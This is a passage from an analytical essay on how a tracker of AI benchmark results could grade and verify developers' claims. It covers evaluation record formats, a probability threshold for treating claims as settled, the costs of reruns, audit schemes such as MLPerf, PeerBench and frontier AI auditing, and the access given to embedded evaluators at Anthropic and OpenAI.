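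| Corrections | June 2026: Epoch AI repaired the benchmark, and its conversion turns 25% into about 44% and 10% into about 18% | None; an older con-leche release could not process the file, which is not a rejection |
| Still open | How much of the fall came from the model, the budget and the questions | How much of the proof was Claude's work |

A tracker with one cell per model would have had room for only one of the two scores, 25% or 10%, although both may be authentic. The full record can include both and show that they come from different versions, budgets and questions.

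### What Every Eval Ever records

The format that Batzner and colleagues designed for their database of evaluation results already holds much of this for benchmark scores. Each test run is stored in a separate file with a random identifier, so the database can keep two conflicting scores for the same model. The table lists the main fields and what a tracker could enter from Larch's launch post.

| Field | Contents | Required? | Larch's 82% |
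|---|---|---|---|
| `schema_version`, `evaluation_id` | Version of the format, name of the run | Yes | Filled in automatically |
| `retrieved_timestamp` | When someone created the record | Yes | The day the tracker copied the post |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | When the test ran | No | Unreported |
| `source_metadata` | Who published the result, whether it comes from a document or directly from a run, and how the evaluator is related to the model | Yes | Larch; a document; first party |
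| `eval_library` | Software that ran the test, and its version | Yes, but "unknown" is allowed | Unknown |
| `model_info` | Model's name and developer, and the hosting service or local software that ran it | Only the name and identifier | Name and developer; hosting service unreported |
| `source_data` | Which test questions | Yes | The public set of 500 bugs |
| `metric_config` | Whether lower is better, and the scale and unit | Only the direction | Higher is better, 0 to 1 |
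| `score_details` | The score, its uncertainty and the number of questions | Only the score | 0.82; the rest unreported |
| `generation_config` | Temperature, token limit, prompt, tools | No | Unreported |
| `detailed_evaluation_results` | Link to a file with every question, answer and score | No | None |

The format requires only one date, the day someone created the record. It has no dedicated field for the announcement date, which is needed to draw a frontier line, so a tracker has to add one to keep the graded record.

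Some technical fields prevent serious mistakes. Perplexity, for example, depends on whether the tester averages the loss over tokens or words. Batzner and colleagues show that the same predictions from Llama-2-7B give a perplexity of 5.47 by one convention and 8.79 by the other. The harness matters even more for agents. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in the Claude Code harness and 42.2% in CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better in CORE-Agent, with 51.1% against 42.2%. A table that omits the harness could therefore rank either model first.

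The field for the evaluator's relationship covers ties to the model's developer but not to the test's maker. A reviewer quoted in *Review summary*, a collection of comments on the format, asked why it left out the dataset's creators, and another comment asked what to enter when one company made the model, the benchmark and the evaluation. Epoch AI's run of o3 would count as "third party", although OpenAI owned the problems. Naming the model's developer, the test's owner and the tester separately would fix this.

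#### What "unreported" means

A field is unreported when nobody filled it in, and "unknown" when someone recorded that the information was missing. In the database, 81% of runs have no entry for the service that hosted the model, and another 18% have it marked unknown. Neither label means the tester used the default setting. This matters because default temperatures differ between programs, as Epoch AI found with GPQA Diamond.

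A field may also be empty because it doesn't apply. For example, a model that runs on the tester's own computer has no hosting service.

The tools that fill the database don't always distinguish a missing score from a bad one. When the converter for one popular test program finds no numeric score for a question, it enters 0 and marks the answer wrong. If a tracker recomputed totals from those files, missing data could lower the score, much as counting failed requests as wrong answers would.

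Batzner and colleagues propose that nobody should edit a record once the database has accepted it. A correction goes in a new file, and the old file gets a link to it. A maintainer can also mark a record as retracted, with a reason, or as disputed, but does not decide which of two valid runs is right. This keeps past analyses repeatable, though anyone who counts records without filtering will include the retracted ones.

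### What Evaluation Cards add

Reuel and colleagues combine these files with descriptions of the benchmarks. They replace the usual "model, benchmark, score" with a longer path that names the benchmark family, any composite index, the benchmark, the subset and the scoring rule. For example, the path for GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" leads to Artificial Analysis' run of MATH-500, where the score measures accuracy on advanced problems. The system then calculates four signals.

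The system's reproducibility check flags a result if the temperature or the token limit is missing. For agents, it also flags a result if the harness, the plan the agent followed, or the agent's limits on time or messages are missing.

The completeness score is the average of 28 fields about a benchmark and its results, each given a value from 0 to 1. The median score is 10.7%, equivalent to three complete fields out of 28. One field is for a link to a plan registered before the test, and it is empty for every benchmark.

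**Provenance.** This signal tells a reader who reported the score and whether every report comes from the developer.

The **comparability** signal applies the audit's 5% threshold to each result. If an outsider measured Larch's model at 76%, the gap would be 6% of the scale, enough to raise the flag.

Missing settings lower the completeness score or raise a flag, but Reuel and colleagues give no letter grades and set no pass mark. If the prompt is missing, their summary for non-specialists says, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." This restraint is fair when the software may have missed a setting the developer published, but it gives developers little reason to publish more. A tracker could withhold the "evidence published" grade until the developer supplies the settings.

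### When to treat a claim as settled

Let *p* be the probability that a claim will hold, *c1* the cost of a false entry and *c2* the cost of a late one. If the tracker calls the claim settled today, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c1*, because the claim is false with probability 1 − *p*. If it waits, the expected cost is *p* × *c2*, because the delay only matters if the claim was true. Settling now is cheaper when

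(1 − *p*) × *c1* < *p* × *c2*, which is the same as *p* > *c1* / (*c1* + *c2*)

If a false entry is three times as costly as a late one, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

To apply the rule to benchmark scores, count a developer's score as holding if a careful outsider's result is no more than five points lower. All seven scores that developers published in Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond comparison held. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not, because its outside score was ten points lower, so including it makes the count seven out of eight. Laplace's rule, a standard cautious estimate, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives 8/10, or 80%. That is above the threshold, so a tracker could treat the next score on this test as settled on launch day. In Donahue's mixture of 15 benchmarks, the average gap was five points and probably only a little over half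 of the scores held, so a score on an arbitrary benchmark should stay at "announced".

The threshold should be higher for a claimed discovery than for a score on a familiar test, because recording a false discovery does more harm than recording a true one late. An inflated score usually stops mattering within months, when better models overtake it, and a score recorded months late misses much of the time in which people are choosing whether to use the model. If these two errors are about equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. A false discovery can stay in the literature for years, and other scientists may build on it or abandon the problem. A true theorem doesn't go out of date, so waiting a few days for a proof checker does little harm. If a false entry is nine times as harmful as a late one, the threshold is 90%. The starting probability is also lower for discoveries, since a developer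 with a good model can easily get a good score but famous problems attract many wrong solutions.

A check is worth running only if it would come out differently for a true claim and a false one. Suppose a tracker gives a claim a 60% chance and a rerun would succeed 95% of the time if the claim is true. If the main worry is that the developer misreported the number, a false claim might survive a rerun 10% of the time. A successful rerun then raises the probability to

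0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10) ≈ 93%

If the worry is that the model trained on the answers, a false claim would pass the rerun as often as a true one, so the probability stays at 60%. Only new or hidden questions would help.

The rule applies only to calling a claim "settled", so a tracker can list the claim before then. A clear label makes a false entry less harmful, and if a labelled false entry does half as much harm as a late one, the threshold for listing falls to 0.5 / 1.5, or 33%. But people often drop the label when they copy a number, as happened with the harness labels on GPT-6 Astra's scores, so the harm is probably greater than a tracker's maintainers would assume. Errors also harm some readers more than others. A company choosing a model may accept a 60% chance that a claim is true, while a government setting a safety rule may not, so a tracker should publish the grade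 and the evidence and let readers apply their own thresholds.

### Who could run the tests, and who would pay

Checking old results is cheap. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all of the roughly 230,000 results in their database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, or 96 cents each, and $368,000 with an expensive one. They assume 1,000 short questions per benchmark and leave out agents, long reasoning and repeated runs. By comparison, ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra alone cost about $359,000. Most of the expense therefore comes from new agent benchmarks, where outside checks are most needed.

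In MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware, companies run the tests themselves and cover most of the cost. They submit code and logs with their results to the organiser, the industry consortium MLCommons, and competitors review these before publication. In the rounds that measure how fast machines run trained models, an auditor also examines a few submissions, including one picked at random. MLCommons lists entries that follow the fixed rules separately from those that change the model or method. Batzner and colleagues count MLPerf among the shared protocols that have made results more comparable.

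Random audits take little work, but they deter cheating only if the penalty is large. If auditors examine one submission in 20, a company that expects to gain $1 million from a false result must stand to lose more than $20 million if caught. For language models, the loss would mostly be reputational, and it is unclear whether it would be that large. Peer review would be easier to adapt to language models, because a developer could show competitors its harness and its model's answers without handing over the model.

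A shared test runner would take over testing from developers. In a simple version, a developer would give the runner access to its model about a week before launch, and the runner would commit in advance to publishing the results from both a standard harness and the developer's own. Companies, governments and donors could share the cost, but no company would sit on the board. Car makers accept a similar system in Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings since 1997.

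A week is enough to run a test like GPQA Diamond but not to measure METR's time horizons, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. A developer that chooses which tests the runner performs can still leave out the ones it expects to do badly on. The runner would need a fixed list of tests, and it would have to retest after launch to confirm that customers got the same model it had tested.

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose PeerBench, a benchmark runner modelled on school examinations, and have built a prototype. Contributors write secret questions and publish a hash, a short code that would change if anyone later altered the questions or answers. Models take the test in a sealed environment that logs every answer. After each round, the organisers retire some questions and release them so that others can check their quality. Anyone may enter a model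 if they repay the computing costs.

Using new questions in each round deals with leaks better than a permanent hidden test does, because a leaked question is soon useless. But new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones, so scores from different rounds need adjusting before they can go on one chart. A sealed environment also works only if the tester has the model. A company that sells access to its model would have to hand over the model itself, or the tester would have to let the questions reach the company's servers, as ARC Prize does now. Repaying the computing costs would also be harder for small laboratories. The bill is trivial for a short quiz, but for a test like ARC-AGI-3 it would be tens of thousands of dollars, which few of them could afford.

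Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent experts use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They consider the first level the best of current practice, recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and say that the top two are not yet feasible.

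Their proposal is about safety, but two of its ideas would also improve a tracker of scores. The first is that auditors should state the conditions under which a finding is valid, and the finding should lapse when those conditions change, since a company can update a model within days of an audit. A tracker's "confirmed" grade should likewise apply to one version of a model, not to a product name. The second is that auditors should disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period when they move to or from the industry.

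Brundage and colleagues want to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and they call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want a nonprofit body with government-approved standards to oversee the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial audits in the United States. The proposal's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, evaluators that would gain work from it, which is a reason to read its case for more auditing with some care. But the same people know best what access an auditor needs.

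### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that much of the information that matters for a risk assessment is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so the company wants outsiders to study it and publish their reasoning. Its requirements for evaluators include expertise and independence, and it says they should not hold equity in the company. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which get less access and more limited rights to publish.

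METR's six-person team has company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact some sensitive findings, as it did in METR's November assessment.

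OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged assessments of long autonomous tasks, deception and cyberattacks. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. This improves on METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's post. A tracker can handle a delay more easily than a redaction, provided the evaluator gives the dates of both the finding and its publication.

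Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The essay appeared in September, after Anthropic had promised the arrangement but before it began. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

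The objection is strong against treating METR as a regulator, but weaker against using it to check whether a company's numbers are authentic. Access to logs and internal data helps greatly with this narrower task, even if the company could later withdraw it. The main danger for a tracker is again biased selection of results, since an evaluator that fears losing access may soften its wording or drop a topic.

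Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Solaiman has an interest in the matter, because Solaiman co-wrote the papers on both record formats and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about evaluation. The comment still suggests a sensible rule for the graded record. If METR reruns a test inside Anthropic and Anthropic redacts the data, the entry should name METR as the checker and Anthropic as the company that controlled the redactions. The claim should not count as confirmed until someone without inside access can repeat the check.
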